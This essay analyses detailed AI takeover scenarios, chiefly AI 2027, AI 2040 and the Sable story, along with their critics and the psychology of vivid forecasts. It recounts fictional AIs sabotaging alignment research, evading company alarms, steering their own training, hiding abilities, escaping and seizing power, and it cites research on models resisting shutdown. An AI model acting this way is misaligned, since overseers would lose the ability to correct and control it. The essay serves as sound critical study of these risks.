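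Vivid writing doesn't always persuade, either. Some psychologists think it can evoke so much imagery unrelated to the argument that people stop following the argument, although some studies find that people remember vivid messages better. If a scenario includes a love affair between two engineers, for example, readers may remember the affair and forget how the AI escaped.

### Experts who imagine too much

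The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that these effects also occur in specialists, even though they already know the possibilities. In exercises that he described in a 2005 book, he asked experts on politics to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert gave the possible outcomes for Canada probabilities that totalled 158%. Tetlock argued that the more specific and vivid the stories became, the harder it was "to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

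The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for events that never happened. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte says there is limited evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy. He reports that the inflation was greater for experts than for well-informed non-specialists, greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and greater when scenarios were more detailed.

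Tetlock's finding is probably the most useful one for critics of AI forecasts. It gives us reason to distrust the estimates of specialists who spend years imagining drastic change in great detail, as people who work on AI safety do. According to Marks, senior staff at Anthropic tend to worry more than junior staff. This may be because they know more about the danger, or because they have imagined more disasters.

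But critics can't assume that people who resist scenarios have better judgment. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters overall, yet scenarios inflated their estimates most, while hedgehogs tended to scoff at strange possibilities. When Tetlock pointed out that the numbers didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, and foxes moved towards the ones they had made during the exercise. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, also found that experts with strong theories were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out differently. A reader who is unmoved by *AI 2027* could have good judgment or could just have a theory that rules it out.

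### Presenting a scenario

None of the experiments above used a takeover story, and most changed only a sentence or two. Measuring the effect of specificity in AI scenarios would require an experiment in which randomly chosen groups read the same core claim in different forms. One group might read only the claim, another a plain list of steps, and a third the same steps as a story. Every group would have to estimate the probability of the core claim, because the probability of the story is a different quantity. Any difference between the second and third groups' answers would come from presenting the steps as a story.

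The existing findings still support stating a probability for the core claim before the story and asking readers to write down their own. Readers whose estimates change after the story can then ask which step changed them. Their first estimates may still be wrong, but they will notice if the story changes them.

The story's own probability should come next to that of the core claim, preferably as a count. An author might write:

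> Imagine 100 futures in which a company builds a misaligned superintelligence. We think people lose control in about 40 of them. In perhaps two of those 40, it happens roughly as in this story.

Nobody can survey 100 futures, so counting may help less here than it did with the 100 men in the health survey. Counting at least makes it hard to think the story is more likely than the claim. The survey also suggests that a reviewer should ask for both numbers instead of only the second.

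A sentence saying that the story is "only one example" is probably too weak to offset the effect of detail, judging by how little the words "whether or not" helped in the Linda problem. Several contrasting stories should work better. Three stories in which an AI escapes from a laboratory and hacks its way to power would all describe the same route. A better set might include an escape, a gradual handover of control by companies and a future in which people notice the danger and stop it. The stories in which people stay in charge need as much detail as the others, because describing only one outcome in detail makes it seem more likely.

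More stories can also make the problem worse, as they did for Tetlock's experts. The author should therefore give a probability for every outcome, including one for futures that none of the stories describe, and make them add up to 100%. If a reader's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 158%, dividing each by 1.58 would turn a 40% chance of takeover into about 25%. This makes the probabilities consistent but assumes that the reader inflated them all by the same proportion. Tetlock's results suggest that the probabilities of dramatic outcomes should be reduced by more.

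## Writing a dated scenario: AI 2027, its critics and the replies

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put dates on nearly everything in *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs from mid-2025 to the 2030s in steps of a few months or less. A panel beside the text shows estimates that change as the reader scrolls. Nearly a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. It is the best available case for seeing which complaints about a detailed scenario matter, because so many people have attacked and defended it.

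### How the authors wrote it

Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI. They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. The introduction to the print edition of *AI 2027* says that the team did this "many times" and was not aiming for any particular ending. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames that simulate the development of advanced AI, and took comments from more than 100 people.

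Supporting forecasts cover computing power, security, the AIs' goals, when automated coding arrives and how fast progress is after that. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says that some of these affected the story much more than others. The team finished the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the story. For the AIs' goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and chose the most likely, which was that the AIs would come to value power and other generally useful things for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that hypothesis a probability of only 10% or 20%. The automated coding forecast came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so it mostly served to explain a date the team had already chosen.

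Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

### The plot

A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. Early in 2027, these systems can do nearly all of the company's coding. China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's best model. Each generation of AI helps to build a better one, and by the end of the year one is superintelligent. Along the way, researchers find signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging their work on alignment. Someone leaks the warnings to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

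In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, governments and companies come to depend on it, and robot factories multiply during 2028 and 2029. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal and merge into one system, Consensus-1, which secretly serves neither country. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI whose reasoning people can follow, and ends up with a superintelligence that does what its developers intended.

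### What the authors claimed and what readers heard

The authors call the scenario their best guess and say they were aiming for predictive accuracy. The story has superintelligence arriving in 2027, but they explain in their first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that it shows "something like our mode" and that their median dates were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely single year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

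The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the other 43% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that 2027 ends without AGI. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the team began writing. It had moved to 2028 by publication, when it was too late to rewrite everything.

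On the most important questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely, but they knew that many smaller details were improbable. They are unsure even about the extinction in the race ending. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they published.

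Many readers took the title as the prediction. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median, and in November 2025 the authors added a note about it to the front page. After Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to about 2030, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The authors are partly to blame for the confusion, since they named the scenario after 2027 and far more people see a title than a footnote.

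### The case for so much detail

Kokotajlo and colleagues think that writing a complete scenario makes authors notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. The slowdown ending is an example. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a version in which humanity had a comfortable margin, in case two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find believable politics that would allow a longer pause, so they published an ending in which people are lucky. They saw from this difficulty how much of their hope depended on alignment being quick to solve. The difficulty may also have reflected the limits of their imagination, but someone who only writes that countries "should coordinate" would not have run into it.

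They also wanted other people to disagree publicly, so that everyone could see years later who was right. Some critics did so by betting. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the authors' milestone of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would turn out less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021. He would pay $800 if he was wrong and receive $100 if he was right, which makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning. The statement that AI might be dangerous would be hard to bet on in this way.

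AI 2027 acknowledges that predicting the arrival of superhuman AI is like predicting how a third world war would go. It compares itself to American wargames about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. The comparison is fair, but it justifies the scenario more as a preparatory exercise than as a "best guess". Officers usually play a wargame many times, with different results. The authors did the same in their tabletop exercises, but the public saw only one story with two endings.

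### Marcus on storytelling

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus argues that AI 2027 uses narrative technique where it should use forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the tricks. For example, just when a reader might ask how anyone built Agent-3, the story moves to the president and his advisers, who have been briefed on it and agree that AGI is probably near. Marcus says that each new Agent is more impressive than the last but that AI 2027 never explains how to build one. The scenario also reminds him of the Linda problem.

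Marcus is right that a gifted writer made the forecast more gripping and that this adds no evidence. But the story does contain a mechanism: AI systems do more and more of the research, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Marcus's best objection is to that mechanism. The fictional company trains its models on examples that other models generate, and he points out that this works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check an AI's answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. This objection would be just as strong if AI 2027 were a dull list of steps. Marcus also expected research agents to remain little more than demonstrations for years, and that prediction has fared worse, since AI companies now rely on such agents.

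Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight developments, each with an independent probability of 5%, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The result is this small mostly because he assumes independence. An AI that was excellent at research would make the later breakthroughs much more likely. If the first development had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had a 50% chance given those before it, the result would be 0.04%, which is ten million times higher but still tiny, as it should be for one detailed route. Marcus also accepts that if a breakthrough comes late, the rest of the story moves back, so some of the probabilities he multiplies concern when events happen, not whether they ever do.

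Finally, he objects to publishing such stories at all. He thinks they help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent, and that a plot about Chinese spies encourages hawks in both countries to race faster. He gives no measurements of these effects, and it would be difficult to get any. But if he is right, making the forecast more accurate wouldn't prevent them.

### The fault in the timeline models

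titotal, the blogger who played chess against Stockfish without its queen, instead went through the code behind the authors' forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. By this they mean an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two models relies on a measurement by the research group METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a given rate of success.

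The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. In one version of the curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is

*t* = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

The first ten doublings take 29 months and the next ten take ten. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so *t* never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, and the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 at the latest. This would happen even if the starting horizon were a billionth of a second. Another critic, Peter Johnson, joked that on this curve "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

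AI Futures Project replied that the curve was a quick approximation to a real possibility, and that nobody should apply it to a sloth. An approximation can be useful even if it eventually breaks down, but this one makes the forecast insensitive to how capable AI is today, which is the sort of evidence a forecast should use. The authors had given curves of this kind a weight of about 45%.

titotal also found that the code misjudged how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools at between 3% and 30%. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accept that this was a bug, and say that fixing it delays the superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, along with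 a few small ones of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

They kept the accelerating curve and now think they gave it too little weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it could reach in a finite time only if progress accelerated. But METR's measure counts an AI's successes without comparing them with people's. An AI could beat every human and still fail more often on longer tasks, so its horizon could be finite. This weakens the argument, and the original write-up of the model acknowledged the problem.

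The larger disagreement is about whether anyone should use models like this. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the existing data, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such forecasts. The authors liked the six curves but replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This shows that people need a probability, but not that a complicated model improves on a rough one. A model can make decisions worse if readers trust it more than they should. For instance, titotal found that a graph the authors had shared as their prediction did not come from either model, and Lifland confirmed this.

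The authors built the final models after they had chosen the year, so these errors weaken the story surprisingly little. For the same reason, the models never supported the story much. Readers who trusted the story because of the graphs misunderstood how the two were related.

### Buterin on the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets aside the question of dates. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet even in the race ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

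He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together, he thinks, this factor of 18 would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. He makes similar arguments about computer security, where programmers with strong AI could find their own mistakes before attackers did, and about manipulation, where people could have their own AI advisers. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

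Lifland told AXRP that the biological weapon was just one mechanism the authors picked, and that in their view people had already lost by the end of 2027. By 2030 the AIs run the economy and the armed forces. Other defenders add that the AIs would design the filters and sensors, and could quietly make them badly. These replies work if all the most capable AIs are on the same side, as they are in the race ending, but not if several independent groups have AIs of similar strength.

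One of Buterin's conditions for a successful defence is that Consensus-1 doesn't control all of the world's physical security, and he says defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. His objection is therefore to the earlier part of AI 2027, where OpenBrain's small lead becomes an enormous one. It also leads him to a different policy from the slowdown ending, which depends on one superintelligence being trustworthy. He wants to spread capable AI widely enough that nobody has to rely on a single system.

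In the slowdown ending, researchers catch Agent-4 and lock it out of the memory it uses to coordinate. The forum writer Wei Dai asked why such a clever system would let them. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, one he had considered before publication. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. He added that anyone who thinks Agent-4 would have talked its way out should expect something more like the race ending. An objection to a step in a scenario can therefore make the reader more worried about takeover.

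### A messier and slower world

Several critics thought the plot was too tidy and that real events would interrupt it. The writer Yitzi wrote an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid self-improvement of AI) into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen. If three independent shocks each had a 30% chance, an author who always wrote the most likely outcome would leave out all three, even though the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%.

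Lifland makes the same point about surprises in general. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a scenario built from the most likely events of each month would never include it, even though it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years. He thinks the authors should probably have included more strange events. But they would have had to choose specific ones, and critics would have pointed out how improbable each was.

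Some interruptions would have little effect. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The authors replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 17% shortfall equals only about six weeks of growth. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects companies to become more cautious and the public to push back as AI spreads. The authors answer that the intelligence explosion takes about a year and happens mostly in secret, so these effects can't stop it.

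That answer relies on the explosion being as fast as they say, which Steve Newman disputes. The authors estimate that reaching full superintelligence would take roughly 100 years of research without AI's help, and about one year with it. Newman appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI made 95% of the work 250 times faster and left the other 5% alone, the research would still take about 5.4 years, with five of those years spent on the 5%.

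Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose answer the authors endorse, says that an AI better than the best human researchers at everything would leave no tasks that are hard to automate, so the remaining bottleneck would be the computing power needed for experiments. He thinks a much better researcher might get over 100 times as much from the same computers. The first claim is close to true by definition, so the dispute is about how much more such a researcher could get from the same computers. Greenblatt's estimate extrapolates well beyond the range of human ability. He may be right, but Newman's doubt is reasonable.

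### What a rewrite could fix

The objections have different targets, and some would disappear if the authors wrote a better story.

| Objection | Target | Would it survive a rewritten story? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably come after 2027 | The dates | No, though later steps may need to change as well |
| The timeline code had errors | The models | The authors can fix the code without touching the story |
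| Agent-4 wouldn't let researchers catch it | One step in one ending | No, if Agent-4 is weaker or the researchers are quicker |
| Some parts of AI research can't go 250 times faster | The speed of the intelligence explosion | Yes, unless the new story allows several more years |
| Other people would have powerful defences too | One AI getting far ahead of the rest | Yes, in any story that needs such a lead |
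| A gripping story persuades people beyond its evidence | The use of a story | Yes |

The dates are the easiest part to criticize, but changing them would affect some of the rest. If the same events happened in the same order eight years later, governments would have eight more years to prepare, and rival companies might catch up. Buterin says his arguments become stronger the longer AGI takes. A slower intelligence explosion would matter even more, because the authors' replies to Leicht and Buterin both rely on a fast one. So Newman's objection about speed, though it looks technical, may be the most important of the six for the core claim.

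### Asking critics for their own scenarios

The AI 2027 authors wanted competing scenarios from the start. AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $100 for finding an error. When Buterin published his response, Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version, according to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a Buterin-inspired scenario whose author took up the challenge. titotal wrote a scenario called "Slopworld", which the AI 2027 authors praised, while noting that titotal had explicitly said it wasn't a forecast.

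Other organisations have also published scenarios. Foresight Institute released two contrasting futures, with contributions from Buterin. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which a shortage of data stalls progress and AI is confined to useful but narrow jobs. Even so, Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he was disappointed by how few good scenarios had resulted from all the attention.

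Some critics resented the request. A reader who finds a mistake in a bridge design doesn't have to design another bridge, and a detailed scenario takes months that most critics can't spare. If only people with a complete alternative may object, many useful objections will never be made. The authors' own practice supports this view, since they paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding faults without first requiring a better forecast from either.

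The request is more reasonable when the critic makes a claim about the future. titotal didn't need to offer an alternative to point out a bug, but someone who says that AI will probably remain an ordinary technology has a picture of the 2030s in mind, and it is fair to ask them to describe it. Writing it down might be as uncomfortable for the critic as the slowdown ending was for the authors. Critics can also commit to such a view with less work, such as by making bets like Basch's or a few dated predictions.

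A rival scenario would also allow a better comparison. Critics often judge *AI 2027* by whether it is certain to come true, a test that any detailed story will fail. Suppose the scenario has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming roughly true and an equally detailed story about a plateau has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both are very unlikely, but the plateau story is ten times as likely. The comparison works only if the two stories contain about the same amount of detail.

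### AI 2040 and the improbability of hope

Optimistic scenarios have just as many steps. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, considers the race ending the only realistic one and says that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He approves of writing hopeful scenarios as long as their authors label them as such.

On 9 July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a much more ambitious one, *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds a superintelligence until 2040. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without Plan A. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim is to spread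 the transition over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Plan A includes the long pause that the team had been unable to write into its first scenario. It also depends on cooperation with China, which Marcus had complained that the first scenario ignored.

Tóth Csaba, one of the first readers to comment, admired the detail but doubted the politics. He reads the plan as assuming that by 2028 political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and its connection to China, which he finds hard to believe of real politicians. He also asks why a government that took superintelligence so seriously would leave it to private companies when it could take them over.

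A critic could express these doubts as probabilities and multiply them in the familiar way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both governments come to fear superintelligence in time, a 30% chance that they then reach a deal, a 70% chance that they can verify it and a 50% chance that it lasts until 2040. The product is about 5%. Anyone who rejects a takeover story because of a low product should either reject Plan A too or accept that a low product doesn't refute a scenario.

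The authors agree that Plan A is unlikely to happen. They call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and say they wrote it as a scenario because doing so exposes weak policies. They argue that most proposals for governing AI fail when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible account of them succeeding. People rarely try this on their own proposals, since it might reveal problems, or on their opponents', since it is a lot of work for little reward. The authors ask critics to compare Plan A with existing plans instead of with a pleasant future in which nobody has to make hard choices.

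A recommendation should be judged against its alternatives, so a plan with a 5% chance of success may be the best one available if the others have a 2% chance. Governments can also make the plan's steps more likely by working on them, which nobody can do for a forecast without changing what it was meant to predict. The low odds still matter because a plan that fails halfway could leave the world worse off than if nobody had started it. For example, a treaty might slow the countries that obey it while a secret project elsewhere gets ahead. The plan's supporters therefore also need to estimate what happens in the other 95% of cases.

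The authors do predict some of what would follow if governments adopted the plan, but these predictions will remain untested if there is no deal in 2029. A critic who disputes them will therefore have to argue, as Tóth did, about how governments and companies would behave in a situation that may never arise.

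## Separating the details that carry the argument from those that illustrate it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called *AI 2027* their best guess, so critics could fairly treat its details as predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares instead present the Sable story, the second of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an illustration of arguments they have already made. Anyone who wants to refute the book therefore has to work out which details those arguments need.

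### The Sable story

Galvanic, a fictional company, sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on a large set of mathematics problems. Sable remembers what it learns, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. As it works, it realises that it wants things its makers did not intend, and that more skills and resources would help it get them. Galvanic has trained it not to escape and has installed alarms, but Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that the alarms don't go off. It shapes its answers so that the next round of training will strengthen its own aims. Copies of Sable later get out, gather resources in secret and eventually release an engineered disease, and people turn to AI for treatment. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent only after people have lost control, and in the end everyone dies.

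In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this opening because it was "plausible and easy to write". They sketch three others. In one, a breakthrough in learning or memory produces a far more general AI. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI improves gradually and people keep patching its faults until, on an otherwise ordinary day, the world's AIs become able to cut humanity out if they coordinate. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

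They also say they made their story less realistic so that readers would find it plausible. They expect the real future to be full of strange details, each of which would make a story harder to believe. An audience in 1925 would have had the same trouble believing a description of social media and obesity. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, but such a fast story would have seemed less believable.

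This is a reasonable account of how fiction works, but it could also protect the story from criticism. The story succeeds if readers find it convincing, and if they find it far-fetched, the authors can say that reality will be stranger still. That may well be true, but it doesn't make any particular far-fetched step more likely.

Critics can reasonably judge parts of the story as predictions, not just as illustrations. In *Part II*, an index to their answers about the story, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They also say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because they think that is realistic.

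### How reviewers treated the story

Some reviewers gave the story a lot of weight. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* found the book's argument urgent but "not well developed", and noted that the first people Sable targets are, "of course", AI researchers. Marcus thought the story weak. Barnett and colleagues objected that a third of the book was fiction. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum had hoped for a detailed account of how AI systems work and why advanced ones could be dangerous, but did not find one.

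Others mostly set the story aside. Transformer's *Book Review* barely uses it and focuses instead on why an AI with different goals from ours would necessarily exterminate us, when humans keep monkeys around. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the plot in a few lines and then reconstructs the book's premises. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, liked the story. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he calls the book's first two parts the best explanation of the case for a general audience, but says he is still not persuaded of the book's thesis.

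Scott Alexander's reaction is harder to classify. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), he counts himself among the people who see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30% chance that AI turns catastrophically against humanity, and he guesses that MIRI's figure is 95–99%. He recommended the book but thought its story sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi", and he wasn't sure whether the writing or the authors' assumptions were to blame. The distinction matters because a dubious assumption might undermine the core claim, whereas bad writing would not.

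Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, in which governments and companies hand power to AI because they are afraid of losing a race. Sable has to take power from people who have not offered it, which requires more steps and more drama. Raemon, a LessWrong user who defends the book in *The title is reasonable*, thinks the story is about as restrained as a story about superintelligence can be. He likes that when human precautions rule out some of Sable's options, Sable tries all the remaining ones and sees which works best. This makes the story harder to dismiss by refuting one option, although it helps less if all the options require Sable to stay hidden.

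### The removal test

We can separate most of the details by removing or replacing each one and asking whether the core claim still has as much support. A replacement must be about as likely as the original and must not rely on whatever the critic objected to. The table applies this test to five details of the story, taking the core claim to be that a misaligned superintelligence would probably take control.

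| Detail | Replacement | Does the core claim still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Sable releases an engineered disease | It uses another weapon, or makes people depend on it economically | Yes, if at least one alternative would work |
| Sable reasons in numbers that people can't easily read | It reasons in words | Yes, but the story needs another reason why monitoring fails |
| Galvanic is fairly careful | Galvanic is reckless | Yes |
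| Only one AI is as capable as Sable | Thousands are | Yes, if they would cooperate against people or people couldn't use some to stop others |
| Sable wants things its makers did not intend | It wants only what they intended | No |

Some details could be cut without being replaced. In the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but hides this to avoid attention. Any other hard problem would work as well, and the argument would be the same without the episode.

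The core claim doesn't depend on Galvanic's caution, since removing it would make Sable's task easier. But in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that if the company were careless, readers might think the AI had won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful than Galvanic. The caution therefore makes the story less likely as a forecast but more useful as an argument, since an AI that can beat a careful company could presumably beat a careless one. A writer who cut every detail the core claim doesn't need would cut this one too, and readers could then raise the objection it was meant to prevent.

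Yudkowsky and Soares write that, instead of a single AI, their book could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when they could win. This shows that the core claim doesn't require a lone AI, but the new story would also have to explain why none of the thousands would warn people or help them. Buterin's criticism of *AI 2027* would apply to this version if people controlled some AIs of similar strength.

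### A retelling with different details

AI in Context, a channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ran part of this test in public when it retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's core arguments. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight main changes and gives two reasons for them, which were to simplify the story and to make Sable more like existing AI systems.

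In the book, Sable gets much better when it runs on many machines at once, and it thinks as a single mind across 200,000 chips. In the video, it runs as many separate copies, reasons in text as current models do, and retrains itself directly instead of subtly influencing Galvanic's planned training. The video also leaves out Sable's long-term memory and includes only one wave of the pandemic. The story still ends in much the same way, and AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might create the danger without a major breakthrough in design.

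This partly answers Alexander, who thought the book's plot depended too much on the gains from running on many machines. The story still makes sense without them, but it may not be as likely. The video's Sable reasons in text that its developers can read, so it should be easier to catch than the book's. The retelling also needs fewer inventions, and it is more likely overall only if that advantage outweighs the greater risk of Sable being caught.

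80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page that accompanies the video, lists sources on how realistic the story is. The sources cover separate steps in the plot, such as models resisting being shut down, models seeming to notice when they are being tested, and a single training run bringing a large improvement. They make the individual steps more believable, but the plot needs these steps to occur together in one system, and the sources don't show how often that would happen.

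### "Details matter"

In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier writes that "details matter" because slightly different stories of takeover suggest quite different research and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. She thinks this proposal follows from the specific belief that danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. She also thinks that the story and the argument both need AI to leap from below human ability to far above it, and that their book hardly defends this assumption. If progress is continuous, people should get more than one chance to learn how to control AI.

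Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument needs no such leap. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until people have already lost. He also denies that gradual progress gives people a second chance. If astronomers detected an asteroid heading for Earth, engineers could draw on what they had learned from earlier space missions, but would still have only one chance to deflect it. Practice on weaker AIs could likewise be useful without letting anyone recover from a mistake with the first AI able to take over.

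In the comments, Clara Collier conceded that her term for the leap was too extreme. She still thought the story needed a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems, since Sable is suddenly able to plan a takeover one night. Another commenter replied that Sable's abilities differ from those of earlier models only in degree, and cited a passage in the book saying that models had been having similar thoughts since 2024. Collier had also written that Sable develops its unreadable way of reasoning, but Galvanic's engineers built it that way. A third commenter noticed that Sable does develop a new way of thinking in that medium, which defeats the alarms and makes it more capable. Collier could therefore correct that detail and still make much the same objection.

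Her strongest point concerns the story's contrast between "deep capabilities" and "shallow tricks". If an author calls the AI's abilities deep and the company's safeguards shallow, the safeguards are bound to fail, but only because of those adjectives. She asks why lessons from current models wouldn't help contain Sable if its behaviour is just a stronger version of what those models do. The book's defenders answer that safeguards have often failed in unexpected ways. For example, models that had learned to refuse dangerous requests in English sometimes answered them in Portuguese. That is a good reason to expect more failures, though developers have also fixed many of those they found.

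Collier and Harms disagree partly because they test the leap against different claims. Collier says she would accept an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone dies, but she objects to the book's claim that everyone will. Without the leap, people would have more time and more relevant experience, which ought to improve their odds even if, as Harms says, they would still have only one attempt that counts. A detail that isn't needed to show that everyone will probably die can therefore be needed to show that everyone almost certainly will, so the removal test is inconclusive until the author says how strong the core claim is.

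The test can also have different results for a claim and for a policy based on it. For example, whether there is one superintelligence or thousands may not change the chance of a takeover much, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use some AIs to watch others.

### Steps that every route shares

The last row of the table is different from the others because no change to the plot can get around it. If an AI wants only what people want it to want, it won't take control against their wishes with a disease, an army or a monopoly. This is a shared step, and comparing very different stories is a good way to find others. Sable escapes from its company, while the AIs in *AI 2027* receive much of their power from governments, so escape isn't a shared step. Secrecy may not be one either, because people could see what was happening and fail to agree on a response. Four steps remain:

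- Somebody builds AI systems that are capable enough, alone or together, to overpower people.
- These systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend and that control over people would serve.
- They turn their abilities into actual power, by taking it or because people hand it over.
- People don't stop them in time.

The Argument finds five premises in the book, some of which are close to these steps. Yudkowsky and Soares argue openly that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost certainly have goals whose pursuit would do so as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review says they also assume, with hardly any argument, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own, and that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs. The assumption about goals supports a shared step, since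 a system that only answered questions well would have no reason to seize power. The assumption about warning signs concerns when to act, and a takeover could happen whether or not it is true.

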